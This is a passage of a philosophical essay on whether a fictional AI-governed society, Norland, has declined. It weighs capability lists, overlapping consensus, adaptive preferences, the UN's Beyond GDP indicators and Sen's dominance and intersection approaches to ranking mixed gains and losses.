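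However, listing capabilities does not help with reproductive choice. Agnes does not object to opportunities she will never use, such as owning a house, but she thinks nobody should have the option of abortion, so it makes no difference to her that the list leaves people free not to have one.

Henrik is harder to include than the consequentialist in the Philosophies article, who could count practical reason as good in itself, because Henrik thinks only pleasure is. He would once have supported political control because officials who face objections make fewer painful mistakes. This reason has become weaker in Norland, where the surveys show that people are happier. He still has a reason to want some control as insurance, since nobody can be certain that the systems will go on making people happy. His support is moral and not a truce with the other three, but it depends on the facts in a way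 that Ruth's does not, because he would withdraw it if the systems became reliable enough.

Ruth accepts nearly everything on the list, but this is weak evidence for it because the list resembles what she already believes. She may also read too much into it. She thinks that people who never question their way of life are wasting their lives, and she would like schools to say so. Agnes could not accept the list if it meant that. Rawls's warning about Kant and Mill applies to Ruth, who has to set aside part of her philosophy, as Agnes does.

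Viktor may have reason to accept political control, though he at first seems certain to reject it. He describes what he wants as delegation, and people who delegate a decision can normally find out how it is going and take it back. If Norlanders could do neither, they would have lost the decision. Viktor may answer that some delegation should be permanent, because people would otherwise interfere and make things worse. But a permanent transfer of public decisions would bind the grandson's generation, who never agreed to it, whereas Agnes's lifelong vow binds only her. If Viktor cares about fair terms between generations, he has a reason to want each one to be able to take decisions back.

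The four could therefore agree on a weaker requirement than Nussbaum's political control. Citizens acting together should be able to find out why a system made a public decision, object to it and take the decision back. Agnes wants this to protect her convent, and Henrik wants it as insurance. Ruth thinks it is part of living by one's own judgment, and Viktor thinks delegation requires it. None of them has to agree that taking part in politics makes a life better.

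### The same loss and different verdicts

People can agree that a capability matters without agreeing that its loss outweighs a gain. In the earlier example, the share of adults who could explain and object to an official decision fell from 70 to 30 percent. Suppose that over the same period Norlanders gained an average of six years of healthy life. All four citizens can list the first change as a loss and the second as a gain.

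Ruth will probably say Norland has declined. Henrik will say it has improved, because six more years of mostly happy life are worth far more to him than some lost insurance. Viktor will agree with Henrik if the remaining 30 percent are enough to notice when something goes wrong. Agnes may choose not to give an overall verdict, since neither change affects what she thinks matters most.

Nussbaum's rule against trade-offs would forbid Henrik's calculation if too many Norlanders have fallen below the threshold for political control. But the four would have to agree on that rule as well as on the list, and Henrik cannot accept the rule without giving up his utilitarianism. Rawls treats it as a political fact that citizens share no way of measuring their conceptions of the good against one another. The four weigh the capabilities differently because they accept them for different reasons, and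 they could agree on the list only because nobody had to give up those reasons.

A deeper consensus, on Rawls's ideal of the citizen, might settle more, but Henrik would almost certainly refuse to join, and Viktor might too. All four would probably sign the grandmother's statement if it said only that Norlanders have lost something important, but probably only Ruth would sign if it added that Norland is worse off overall.

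## Do people in different cultures in fact agree on such a list?

Agnes, Henrik, Ruth and Viktor are invented, and so are their reasons for agreeing. Real evidence exists about which lists governments will sign and what people say they value. Neither kind of evidence directly shows an overlapping consensus, because that also depends on why people agree.

### Agreeing on rights without agreeing on reasons

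The best-known agreement across cultures is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in December 1948. Forty-eight states voted for it, none voted against and eight abstained. It covers much of what Nussbaum later put on her list, including life, education, work, leisure and freedom of thought. Article 21 gives everyone the right to take part in the government of their country, directly or through freely chosen representatives. This is close to the political half of the capability Nussbaum calls "control over one's environment".

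Delegates managed this partly by not saying what the rights are based on. Brazil wanted the first article to say that God made people in his image, and an earlier draft said that nature gave them reason and conscience. The final text mentions neither God nor nature.

The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in UNESCO's inquiry into the basis of human rights, described a meeting of one of UNESCO's national commissions at which someone was amazed that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The champions replied that they agreed about the rights as long as nobody asked them why. People often misattribute this remark to the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

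The remark is as consistent with a truce as with an overlapping consensus. If nobody asks why, nobody learns whether a delegate supports religious freedom because he believes coerced faith is worthless or because his government needs allies that year. Rawls distinguishes the two by whether the support would survive a change in the balance of power, which a single vote can't show.

Saudi Arabia, which abstained, objected to the right to change one's religion, but Pakistan's foreign minister defended that right as a Muslim, so the disagreement was not simply between religions. The other abstainers were South Africa, which was introducing apartheid, and six communist states. The United Nations had only 58 members at the time, and most of Africa was still under colonial rule. Agreement later widened, and 171 states reaffirmed their commitment to the Declaration at a conference in Vienna in 1993.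 But Article 21 calls for free elections without specifying how well citizens must understand what their government does. Norland's government could therefore sign the article again, because it still holds free elections.

### A list that governments asked for

More recently, UN member states asked for a limited number of "country-owned and universally applicable" indicators of progress to complement gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces. They did so in the Pact for the Future, which they adopted by consensus in September 2024. In May 2025 the Secretary-General appointed 14 experts to propose the indicators, with the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig as co-chairs. *Counting What Counts* (High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, 2026) proposes 31 indicators, 14 of which measure eight domains of current well-being.

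| Part of the list | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Peace, human rights and respect for the planet | Conflict deaths; people reporting discrimination or harassment; violence against women by partners; greenhouse gas emissions; biodiversity |
| Well-being: material conditions and work | Household disposable income; labor underutilization; time spent on unpaid domestic and care work |
| Well-being: health | Healthy life expectancy; low-birthweight babies |
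| Well-being: education | Basic reading and mathematics; computer and communications skills |
| Well-being: security | Homicides; feeling safe walking alone after dark |
| Well-being: subjective well-being | Life satisfaction |
| Well-being: social cohesion | Loneliness |
| Well-being: quality of institutions | Satisfaction with one's last experience of public services |
| Well-being: environmental quality | Fine particles in city air; safe drinking water |
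| Equity and inclusion | Wealth share of the richest 1 percent; income inequality; poverty; women's hourly pay relative to men's; rural access to roads; overlapping deprivations |
| Sustainability and resilience | Produced capital; young people not in work, education or training; years of life lost to early death; trust in other people; confidence in the civil service; environmental assets |

The group drew nearly half of the indicators from the Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members had adopted in 2015. It chose the eight domains partly because other national and international measures of well-being consistently include them. This overlap is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems because, as with the philosophers' lists, the people who design these measures read one another's work. The group names the schemes of six countries as inspiration.

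Bhutan, one of the six, is harder to explain as a case of borrowing. At the United Nations meeting that launched the report, Bhutan's delegate traced its policy of Gross National Happiness to a development philosophy its king put forward more than fifty years ago. Bhutan now measures nine domains and uses the results in national planning. Its aims resemble the group's, which gives some support to the idea that people from different traditions value similar things.

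The experts also think AI could speed up productivity growth, cause mass unemployment and spread new weapons, so it would be "myopic" to judge its value to society by its contribution to GDP alone. They add that AI could change how people define and measure progress, and that it will probably affect every part of their framework. The grandmother could welcome all of this, but she would still have to check whether any of the 31 indicators covers her own complaint.

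### No indicator for having a say

Several of Nussbaum's capabilities roughly match indicators in the table. Healthy life expectancy covers life and health, the figures on violence cover part of bodily integrity, and those on loneliness and trust partly reflect affiliation. Income and work cover part of the material side of control over one's environment. But no indicator measures the political side, such as whether people can vote freely, criticize their government or get a decision changed. None measures practical reason either, although reading and mathematics help people develop it.

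The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Interim Progress Report* (2025) started from Sen's capabilities and included "agency", both individual and collective, in its description of well-being. Its examples of possible indicators included agency, a sense of purpose and the ability to participate in societal decisions. By May 2026, the group had replaced the "governance" domain, which the interim report had described as being safe, respected and empowered, with "quality of institutions", whose only indicator was satisfaction with public services. The final report does not explain why agency and participation are missing.

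Political caution may be part of the reason. Many of the people the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP consulted warned it against "politically sensitive or methodologically contested indicators", and a published figure on whether citizens have a say is highly sensitive for an authoritarian government. Missing data is a less convincing explanation, because the group included satisfaction with public services although only 18 percent of countries have data on it, and the Sustainable Development Goals already contain an alternative indicator, the share of people who believe that decision-making is inclusive and responsive.

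A more principled explanation is that the group deliberately measures only outcomes, and it treats "effective and inclusive governance" as an enabler, meaning something that helps a society produce well-being. On this view, having a say is useful for getting good schools and clean water but is not part of living well. Henrik would agree, but Ruth would not. The International Science Council's *Rethinking measurement of Human Development* (2025) also conflicts with this view, because its foreword includes agency among the essential components of development.

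Human rights, explicitly including civic and political rights, are one of the experts' three founding principles. The experts also warn that some violations, such as torture, cannot be reduced to numbers and need other kinds of monitoring. So the omission of political control from the most recent international list does not show that people across cultures think it unimportant, though it does leave the list of little help to the grandmother.

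The list might even count against her. If an AI examiner answers appeals politely and within minutes, more Norlanders will probably be satisfied with public services, and their institutions will appear to have improved. Confidence in the civil service may also rise. The list could still reveal other problems. The share of young people not in work, education or training might go up, and so might the wealth of the richest 1 percent if a few people own the AI systems. Labor underutilization is a less reliable measure because it includes people who want more work but leaves out those who have stopped wanting any.

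### Why governments support the list

The list met objections even without an indicator of political control. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the launch in May 2026, Pakistan questioned why peace, human rights and respect for the planet should rank above everything else. Russia said an imbalance in favor of human rights or the environment would be unacceptable and objected to subjective measures. China asked for objective indicators and warned against imposing a single model on countries with different cultural values.

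These disagreements may reflect governments' interests as well as cultural differences. Russia said that subjective measures could lower a country's overall score and make it lose access to finance. Among the project's supporters, the Philippines, speaking for a group of middle-income countries, said that the project was valuable partly because it could inform access to financing and support. Many of these countries are too rich by GDP to qualify for cheap loans, and a broader measure might show that they still need them. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also supported the project, but did not think that decisions about such loans should be its main focus.

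A government that supports a list because it hopes for cheaper loans may stop if the loans don't come. That would make the agreement a modus vivendi, even if some delegates sincerely believe in it. Delegates also speak for governments, which may value different things from the people they govern.

Governments have discussed the list since May but have not yet adopted it. A paper summarizing more than 160 submissions went to member states in September. According to the United Nations (2026), the talks resumed on 10 November under Spain and Malaysia, who plan to hold consultations and then negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Some countries are acting before there is a resolution. Mexico, for example, has already matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics.

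### Asking people what they value

Interviews avoid the problem of governments speaking for their citizens. For *Voices of the Poor*, a World Bank project published in 2000, researchers held discussions with more than 20,000 poor people in 23 countries. They asked open questions about what makes a life good or bad instead of offering a list to choose from. People in very different places gave similar answers. They wanted enough to live on, health, security, good relations with others, and freedom of choice and action. They often spoke of powerlessness, and of officials and employers who humiliated them.

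This is some of the best evidence that people want control over their lives whatever their culture, because nobody prompted them to mention it. However, the researchers sorted the answers into categories, and a broad category such as "freedom of choice and action" can make different wishes look alike. A farmer who wants to stop depending on a moneylender and a woman who wants to leave the house without permission both want freedom, but they may not support each other's claims. The participants were also all poor and had directly felt other people's power over them. It's unclear whether prosperous people with courteous AI advisers would say the same.

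Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, from whom Nussbaum borrowed the idea of secure capabilities, tested her list more directly. For their book *Disadvantage* (2007), they conducted roughly a hundred interviews in Israel and England with disadvantaged people and people who provide services to them. They began with open questions, then showed people a list based on Nussbaum's and asked which items mattered most. Six stood out: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, affiliation, control over one's environment, and senses, imagination and thought.

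The grandmother can take some encouragement from the fifth item, control over one's environment. But that item also covers property and work, so someone worried about eviction could choose it without caring about politics. Practical reason did not make the top six. The interviews let people explain and reconsider their answers, which a questionnaire rarely does. But a hundred people in two countries cannot represent humanity, and showing them Nussbaum's categories may have influenced what they said.

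In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and colleagues tried to measure how much people value different aspects of well-being. They compiled 136 aspects from philosophy, psychology and economics, then had about 4,600 Americans choose between pairs of options that offered more of some aspects and less of others. Respondents gave especially high weight to family, health, security, values and freedom, along with happiness and life satisfaction. Such choices can reveal priorities that ratings hide, because people can rate everything as very important but cannot choose both options. The choices were hypothetical, though, and because all the respondents lived in the United States, the study provides little evidence about agreement between cultures.

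The Global Flourishing Study has much wider coverage. Its first wave surveyed more than 200,000 people in 22 countries. Tyler VanderWeele, Byron Johnson and colleagues reported the results in 2025, and the same people are due to be surveyed every year for several years. The questions cover happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Indonesia had the highest average score and Japan the lowest, although people in different countries may use a ten-point scale differently.

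The study can show how people are doing in these areas and, as later waves come in, how their lives change. But the researchers chose the areas, partly because they believed nearly everyone wants these things, so the results can't show that participants would have chosen the same ones. For example, an Indonesian who reports that her life has meaning has not said that meaning belongs on a list for judging societies. The areas also don't include having a say in public decisions.

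### Shared answers and shared reasons

Suppose a survey asked the four Norlanders to rate, from 0 to 10, how important it is that citizens can take back a public decision, and all four answered 8. Their answers would match, but Henrik, who wants this power only as insurance, might answer 3 after ten more years of reliable AI systems, while Ruth would still answer 8. To find out whether the four have an overlapping consensus, a researcher would have to ask why each person gave that answer and what would change it.

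Survey questions also tend to be about what people want for themselves, whereas a shared baseline concerns what matters for everyone. Two neighbors of different faiths might both give freedom of worship a 10, yet each be glad to see the other's temple closed. They would give the same rating but disagree about whose worship a society should protect.

People who agree on what matters for everyone can still disagree about how much each thing matters, and a survey only of which items belong on the list would not show this. Ruth and Henrik, for example, both accept health and political control, but they weigh them so differently that they reached opposite verdicts on Norland.

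All 14 members of the UN's High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP likewise put their names to a list of 31 indicators, but after long discussion they could not agree on a headline measure to summarize them. Some of the difficulty was technical, but the group also acknowledges that combining indicators requires value judgments, and that even combining income with inequality means deciding how much inequality a society should tolerate. Governments are also divided. Some want a single number, some want a few, and others want none. Publishing the indicators separately let the experts recommend the same list without settling how much each item should count.

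## Can the baseline stay fixed when people's values change?

The UN experts, the people in the surveys and the four Norlanders each gave their views at a single point in time. But a comparison of Norland with its past covers several decades, and values can change as much as incomes over that period. Soon nobody in Norland may care about contesting public decisions. The grandmother would then have to explain how people can lose something that none of them misses, and why the baseline should rest on her generation's agreement rather than her grandson's.

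### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. His new preference is adaptive, meaning that he formed it by adjusting to what he could get. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster uses this story to argue against the utilitarian view that we should satisfy people's desires. On that view, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, because he no longer wants them, yet he would have been better off if someone had given them to him. The view also gives no guidance if desires adapt without limit, because then whatever we do will satisfy them.

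Elster's idea of adaptive preferences is narrow. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that the fox changes his mind without noticing, because wanting what he can't have is painful. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) contrasts him with a fox who deliberately learns to like sweeter fruit that hangs lower, which is sensible planning. The grandson fits neither case, since he never wanted a say in public decisions. Sen and Nussbaum use the idea more broadly, to include people who grew up expecting little.

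### Contentment among deprived people

One of Sen's examples comes from India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. 48.5 percent of widowers but only 2.5 percent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, although the widows were more often malnourished. A government that relied on these answers would have treated the widowers first.

Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, describes how such contentment arises. Deprived people may be used to inequality and see no prospect of change, so they enjoy "small mercies" and limit their desires to avoid disappointment. They may also come to accept the inequality as legitimate, which helps it survive. Some scholars had noted that a rural Indian woman asked about her own welfare might find the question unintelligible or describe her family's welfare instead. They doubted that the idea of personal welfare applied to her society.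 Sen replies that hunger and illness harm her whether or not she has thought about her own welfare. He also says that politics or paid work outside the home can sharply change how women see their interests.

Sen (1985) also makes an argument in *The Standard of Living* that doesn't depend on extreme hardship. Someone can say without contradiction that she still values a thing but has learned to be happy without it, so happiness does not measure what she values. Desire is not much better as a measure, because wanting something is a poor reason to value it, even though valuing it is a good reason to want it. By this argument, neither the grandson's lack of interest in having a say in public decisions nor his grandmother's longing for one shows whether it is valuable.

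Satisfaction can mislead in comparisons over time even when everyone ranks the alternatives the same way. Sen gives an example with two bundles of goods, which the table adapts to two generations of Norlanders.

| | Satisfaction with the old arrangement | Satisfaction with the new arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmother's generation | 6 | 4 |
| Grandson's generation | 9 | 7 |

Both generations prefer the old arrangement. But surveys would show an improvement, because the older generation's satisfaction under the old arrangement was 6 and the younger generation, which is easier to please, has a satisfaction of 7 under the new one. The actual disagreement in Norland is harder to settle because the grandson prefers the new arrangement, so the two generations don't share a ranking.

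Nussbaum objects that using satisfaction as a benchmark favors the status quo, because people adjust to unjust conditions. She judges preferences by their content as well as their origin. For example, SEWA, an organization of self-employed women in India, made videos to tell women about their options. Nussbaum says nobody would call the videos progress if they taught women to hide in the house all day. She therefore gives no weight to a habitual preference against a central capability, but does give weight to an equally habitual preference for one. This favors the grandmother over her grandson, even though her attachment to contesting decisions may be as much a product of upbringing as his indifference.

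A researcher could use the same reasoning to identify a loss in Norland even after everyone who remembers the old arrangement has died. But the widows' case was easier, because a doctor could confirm that they were malnourished and hardly anyone doubts that malnutrition is bad. The researcher could likewise count how many Norlanders can explain and object to an official decision, but people disagree about whether that ability matters. Because people adapt to their circumstances, Norlanders could be content and still have lost something, but adaptation alone doesn't prove that they have.

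### Choosing well within limits

The philosopher Serene Khader thinks outsiders often wrongly conclude that reasonable people have adaptive preferences. A review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* describes three such mistakes. An outsider may assume that people want what they choose, when they are making the best of bad options. He may overlook a forced trade-off, as when a woman risks HIV because she could lose her income and physical safety if she refused her husband. Or he may mistake an unfamiliar way of flourishing for deprivation. Khader also points out that the Bengal widows may have chosen well. A mother who goes hungry so that her children can eat may care more about them than about herself, or may expect them to look after her later.

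The grandson may be making the best of bad options too. If appeals take months and never succeed, he is right not to bother with them, and Norland should fix the appeals process before it tries to change his attitude.

Khader calls a preference adaptive if it conflicts with basic flourishing, arose in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and might change if the person examined it and lived in better conditions. Norland could test the last part by giving some young people a year on a council with real power and seeing whether they still thought public decisions were not worth their time. The review's objection is that if someone chose reasonably and only her conditions were bad, nothing is wrong with her preference, so there is no reason to call it adaptive.

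*What are Adaptive Preferences?* answers this by separating two meanings of the term. Calling a preference adaptive can mean that it is a poor guide to the person's own interests, or to what she is entitled to. The fox's preference is a poor guide only to his interests, since nobody owes him grapes. A widow who sensibly puts her children first may know her own interests well, but her acceptance of hunger is not evidence of how much food she is owed. Likewise, the grandmother can say that her grandson's indifference is not evidence of what Norland owes its citizens, without calling him irrational.

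Some adaptation is healthy. Nussbaum thinks it is often good that adults stop hoping to become the world's best opera singer or basketball player. Disability is a more difficult case. Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who writes about disability, argues that the capability approach treats physical disability as the absence of a basic good, and so has to dismiss disabled people who value their lives as they are, even though many of them are flourishing. *What's Wrong with “You Say You're Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?* (Marsh, 2019) quotes her warning that most people in the 1950s thought it common sense that being gay was less good than being straight. The grandmother's certainty that her grandson's life lacks something could be a similar prejudice.

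*What are Adaptive Preferences?* replies that people can have the same capability in different forms. A deafblind writer whom Barnes quotes describes a rich world of touch, so she has the use of her senses. Many disabled people do lack capabilities because others shut them out of schools, jobs and politics, but few of them value being shut out. This is a good reply, so the grandmother should check whether her grandson can influence public decisions in some other way before she calls him deprived.

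### The diagnosis needs a list

Calling a preference adaptive in any of these ways requires some idea of which goods matter. Nussbaum's version seems circular because her list is supposed to come from agreement among people with reliable preferences, but preferences count as reliable only if they favor what is on the list. A similar circularity arose with Rawls's "reasonable" citizens.

*What are Adaptive Preferences?* proposes that people's rejection of a capability counts as long as they have had it and do not value it. If someone gave up comfort to join a religious order, their rejection of comfort counts, but a woman's rejection of economic independence does not count if she never had the chance to earn her own money. By this rule, the grandmother's opinion about political control counts and her grandson's does not. But after her generation has died, nobody in Norland will have had the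 capability, so even a rejection by the whole country would not count.

The paper also holds that the list changes over time, because people can reasonably expect more as technology and society advance. Someone in the sixteenth century could be as unhealthy as the widows of 1944 and still have everything on the list of the time, so that person's preferences would be reliable even though the widows' were not. The paper has rising expectations in mind, but expectations could also fall. If Norlanders come to expect less control and shorten their list to match, the grandson will have everything on it, and his preferences will count as reliable again. His grandmother would have to use an older list to call them unreliable.

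### Which generation's agreement?

If a baseline rests on an overlapping consensus, someone has to decide which date's consensus to use, because the doctrines behind it can change, and AI may help change them. Suppose that everyone in the grandmother's youth accepted health, affiliation and practical reason. Forty years later, Agnes's order lets an AI system choose each novice's work and teaches that accepting its choice is holier than choosing. Henrik's fellow utilitarians have found that planning makes people anxious. Liberals like Ruth now think that a life matched to one's tastes is free enough, and engineers like Viktor are glad to be rid of the effort. All four doctrines have dropped practical reason, for different reasons. Everyone now also accepts a new item, access to a trustworthy AI adviser.

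| Anchor for the baseline | Items on it | What it shows if planning for oneself has died out and everyone has an adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus at the start | Health, affiliation, practical reason | A loss |
| Consensus at the end | Health, affiliation, AI adviser | A gain |
| Only items accepted at both times | Health, affiliation | No change |
| Idealized agreement | Whatever people would accept in good conditions | Probably a loss |

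The consensus at the start has the advantage that nothing AI does later can alter it, but it also preserves the mistakes of its time. Nussbaum notes that in most societies men have regarded sex with an unwilling wife as their right and have resented laws against marital rape as an attack on their liberty. Measured against a baseline from a time when people generally accepted that right, those laws would be a loss. One could answer that wives never agreed to that right, so it was never part of a real consensus. That is a fair answer, but few past agreements included everyone, and the grandmother would have to show that hers did.

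Using the consensus at the end of the period as the standard takes in whatever people have learned since the start. However, the changes being judged can then alter the standard, just as the poverty line moved with the state benefit. A government could try to get a good verdict by changing its citizens' values without changing their situation.

If the baseline contains only what people accepted at both times, neither generation can complain that the other's values are being forced on it. If health had collapsed in Norland, both would have to call that a loss. But the loss of practical reason doesn't count as a decline under this baseline, and comparing more dates can only shorten the list of shared items. If three generations accept an item, a fourth rejects it and a fifth accepts it again, the item stays off the list.

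An idealized agreement is what people would accept if they were well informed, free from fear and familiar with the alternatives. It would probably include practical reason because, as in the imagined referendum, people would already be using it to decide. The agreement seems not to be tied to a date, but whoever describes the ideal conditions also lives at a particular time. Better conditions may not help either, because Arneson worries that injustice can damage people's preferences beyond repair. If the grandson's upbringing had done this to him, the idealized agreement could lead to the same verdict as the consensus at the end.

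One could also avoid the problem by not relying on agreement. Jecker (2021), in *What We Have Reason to Value*, first asks what kind of being a human is, and then what respect for such a being requires. She discusses the philosopher Eva Kittay's daughter Sesha, who has profound intellectual disabilities and could not take part in any agreement. Jecker thinks Sesha commands respect because she is human, and that society owes her support for the capabilities she can have. Since Sesha cannot reflect on a plan of life, respecting her does not require helping her make one. Most Norlanders are born able to learn to reflect on a plan of life, so they have a claim to practical reason even if every doctrine in the country has dropped it.

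This is the firmest of the anchors, but it may not protect everything the grandmother cares about. Jecker adapts Nussbaum's list, and her version of control over one's environment covers only the immediate physical environment, not politics. Her approach also has the problem Katzer found in deriving a list from human nature, and people who don't care about an item on the list could raise the alienation objection.

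### Revision and drift

Nussbaum leaves her list open to "supplementation (or deletion)", so the grandson could say that Norland did only what she allows when it deleted practical reason.

To answer him, we have to distinguish justified revision from drift, in which an item disappears without anyone having good reason to remove it. Being able to give a reason is not enough to justify a revision. Followers of all four Norlander doctrines had reasons for dropping practical reason, and the fox had one for giving up the grapes. The fox's reason was suspect because he would not have thought of it if he could have reached the grapes. Likewise, if Norlanders began to find planning pointless only after they had forgotten how to plan, their reason is probably an excuse.

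Indian constitutional law suggests another safeguard. During the Emergency of the 1970s, Indira Gandhi's large parliamentary majority passed amendments that removed crucial civil liberties. India's Supreme Court holds that some features of the constitution are too essential for even an amendment to remove. Nussbaum compares citizens' basic entitlements to these features, arguing that a society may not give them up for greater prosperity or even security. This is hard to reconcile with her willingness to delete items from the list, unless some items are harder to delete than others. The best candidates for protection are the items people need in order to revise the list, such as free speech and practical reason.

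### Regression as blocked learning

The social philosopher Rahel Jaeggi (2025), in *Précis*, a summary of her book *Progress and Regression*, judges social change by how it comes about and not by its results. A society progresses when it solves problems in a way that builds on experience, and it regresses when something systematically blocks this learning. When drought hits a farming society, for example, the lack of food is a first-order problem. If droughts come regularly and the society still builds no storehouses, it has a second-order problem, because its institutions and beliefs prevent it from responding. For Jaeggi, progress and regression concern second-order problems, and so depend on whether a society has "learned to learn".

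Jaeggi thinks people can recognize progress without first knowing what is good, and that they find out what is good by making progress. Societies move away from problems without knowing where they will end up, just as the inventor of the telephone was not aiming at the smartphone. We can therefore use her test to examine a change of values without relying on either generation's list.

Practical reason might have dropped off Norland's list in two ways. In the first, some towns let AI systems plan people's careers and others did not. People moved between the towns, compared their lives, argued about them and changed the systems several times, and most eventually decided that planning for oneself mattered less than they had thought. In the second, schools stopped teaching people to plan because advisers made it seem unnecessary, and a generation later nobody could say what planning had been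 for. Comparing the lists before and after would not distinguish the two histories, because the lists are the same in both. Jaeggi's test would treat the first history as learning and the second as regression.

Her test also gives a reason to worry about the first history. If later Norlanders cannot examine how they live, they cannot find out whether their parents were wrong to drop practical reason. A society that dropped play from its list could still discover that this was a mistake, but it would have much more trouble discovering that it was wrong to drop practical reason, even if it had made the decision carefully.

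The test misses some problems, though. Jaeggi says that people's expectations shape what they see as a problem. If no Norlander expects to contest a decision, the inability to do so causes no crisis, and nothing prompts the country to learn. This is the problem of the contented widows at the level of a whole society. A visitor could point out what was missing only if she already had some idea of what people should be able to do.

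It is also unclear who has to do the learning. Jaeggi attributes the learning to "forms of life", meaning bundles of social practices and institutions. The grandson could say that Norland's AI systems find their own errors and redesign their own procedures, so the country is better at learning than ever.

Learning can serve bad ends too, as when a secret police force studies its failures and becomes better at catching dissidents. Jaeggi could reply that solving one kind of problem is not enough, because the solution also has to fit with the rest of social life. She says that growth in productive power is not progress if it does not go well for individuals. This is plausible, but judging whether things go well for individuals requires a standard like the lists, which her test seemed not to need. Klement, in *Functional Learning as an Ideology*, adds that Jaeggi's idea is too abstract as it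 stands and doesn't adequately address conflicts between learning processes. For example, Norland might be learning quickly in medicine while its citizens forget how to argue about policy.

Jaeggi's test is therefore better used to check changes to a list than to replace one. The grandmother could start with her generation's list and add whatever later generations value. She would delete an item only if people who had the capability gave it up after comparing life with and without it, and only if their descendants could restore it. This rule would have let societies drop the husband's supposed right, since people who had lived under it argued against it and could have brought it back. It would almost never let her delete practical reason, because descendants who lacked it could rarely restore it.

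The rule puts the burden of proof on the young, and the grandson can complain about that. But unlike him, his grandmother has lived under both arrangements. He might answer that she came to the new one too late in life to judge it fairly.

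## Has a society declined if some goods rise while others fall?

Even if the grandmother and her grandson agreed on a list, Norland could improve on some items and decline on others. Suppose they settle on five items, and a researcher gives Norland a national average score from 0 to 100 on each.

| | A generation ago | Now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 70 | 85 | +15 |
| Material conditions | 65 | 90 | +25 |
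| Practical reason | 70 | 60 | −10 |
| Affiliation | 70 | 62 | −8 |
| Control over public decisions | 60 | 40 | −20 |

### Better in some ways and worse in none

According to Sen, judging a standard of living requires asking which things are valuable and how valuable each one is. Answering the first question is enough for some comparisons. If one state has more of some valuable thing than another and no less of any, it is better, however much each thing matters. Sen calls the resulting ranking the "dominance partial ordering". It is partial because it leaves some pairs of states unranked.

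Sen mentions the long dispute over how early industrialization affected the British working class. Between 1780 and 1820 the death rate fell fairly steadily, while workers' wealth hardly rose. If those are the only two items on the list, the period was an improvement by the dominance criterion. Between 1820 and 1840 workers seem to have become a little richer, but the death rate began to rise, so the period was neither an improvement nor a decline by that criterion. This result depends on what is on the list, though. Sen thinks wealth is only a means to living well, and if we remove it without replacing it, the second period becomes a decline.

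Dominance cannot rank Norland's two periods either, because two items rose and three fell. A longer list generally makes a ranking less likely, because one item moving in the opposite direction from the others is enough to prevent it.

A mixed comparison does not mean that the two periods are equally good. If they were, a small improvement to either would make it the better one. But if the earlier health score had been 71 instead of 70, the comparison would still be mixed.

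Dominance can also miss a decline if we only compare each period with the one just before it. Suppose we score only health and control, which start at 70 and 60, move to 80 and 50, and end at 68 and 55. In each step one score rises and the other falls, so neither step counts as a decline, even though both scores end lower than they started.

The method also assumes that more of an item is never worse. Sen warns that this causes difficulty if people value something in some cases and object to it in others. Viktor, the engineer, thinks hours spent contesting decisions are wasted, so he would not call an increase in them an improvement. Sen suspects that most such cases concern means, and that the problem largely goes away when we ask what the means are for. That seems right here, because Viktor accepts that citizens need the power to take a decision back. The list should therefore include that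 power instead of the hours spent contesting decisions.

### Weighing the gains against the losses

To rank the two periods, we have to decide how much each item counts, which was also the difficulty with Rawls's index. If all five count equally, Norland's average rises slightly, from 67.0 to 67.4. If control counts twice as much as each of the others, the average falls from 65.8 to 62.8. The average falls whenever control has more than about 22 percent of the total weight and the other four items share the rest equally. Equal weighting gives control 20 percent, so a very small increase in its weight reverses the result.

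The scores matter as much as the weights, and they also depend on value judgments. If the researcher had scored present material conditions at 87 instead of 90, the equally weighted average would have fallen to 66.8. In the London Review of Books' *On Ethics and Economics*, a reviewer of Sen's lectures doubts that we can separate the size of a person's gain or loss from how much it should count in an overall judgment. The same doubt applies to Norland, because to score the fall in control from 60 to 40, someone had to decide which failures to take a decision back were serious and which were minor.

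Sen's response to disagreement about weights is the "intersection approach". *Non-welfaristic theories of justice* (Brun and Tungodden, 2004) describes it as accepting only those judgments that follow from every relevant set of weights. Suppose the two admissible sets are equal weighting and double weight for control. They lead to different judgments about whether Norland has declined, so the approach leaves the two periods unranked. It can still rank other pairs, such as Norland before and after a reform that lets citizens question the AI systems' reasons and reverse their decisions, if the reform raises control to 55 and practical reason to 65 and changes nothing else.

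| | A generation ago | Now | After the reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 67.0 | 67.4 | 71.4 |
| Control counts double | 65.8 | 62.8 | 68.7 |

The reformed Norland ranks above the Norland of a generation ago under both sets of weights. It would not rank higher by dominance, because practical reason, affiliation and control would all still be lower than they were. If the other items share the remaining weight equally, the reformed Norland would rank lower only if control had more than about 57 percent of the total weight.

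How many pairs the intersection approach can rank depends on which sets of weights are admissible. If every set of positive weights is admissible, it ranks the same pairs as dominance, and if only one set is, it ranks every pair. People can narrow the range without agreeing on exact numbers. For example, if everyone thought that health and material conditions together deserved at least 60 percent of the weight, Norland would have improved, however they divided the weight between those two and among the other goods. If everyone thought the two deserved no more than 20 percent, it would have declined. Henrik, the utilitarian, could probably accept the first condition, and Ruth, the liberal, could probably accept the second, so the four Norlanders would still have no shared verdict.

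Brun and Tungodden's more technical objection concerns the Pareto principle, which economists commonly accept. Under this principle, a change is an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, usually judged by each person's own preferences. An index can conflict with it. If all Norlanders would happily give up ten points of control for two points of income, an index that gives control enough weight will show a decline even though everyone prefers the change. Sen thought that such conflicts arise partly because an index does not reflect how citizens themselves rank the alternatives. Brun and Tungodden prove that the intersection approach removes the conflict only if everyone has identical preferences.

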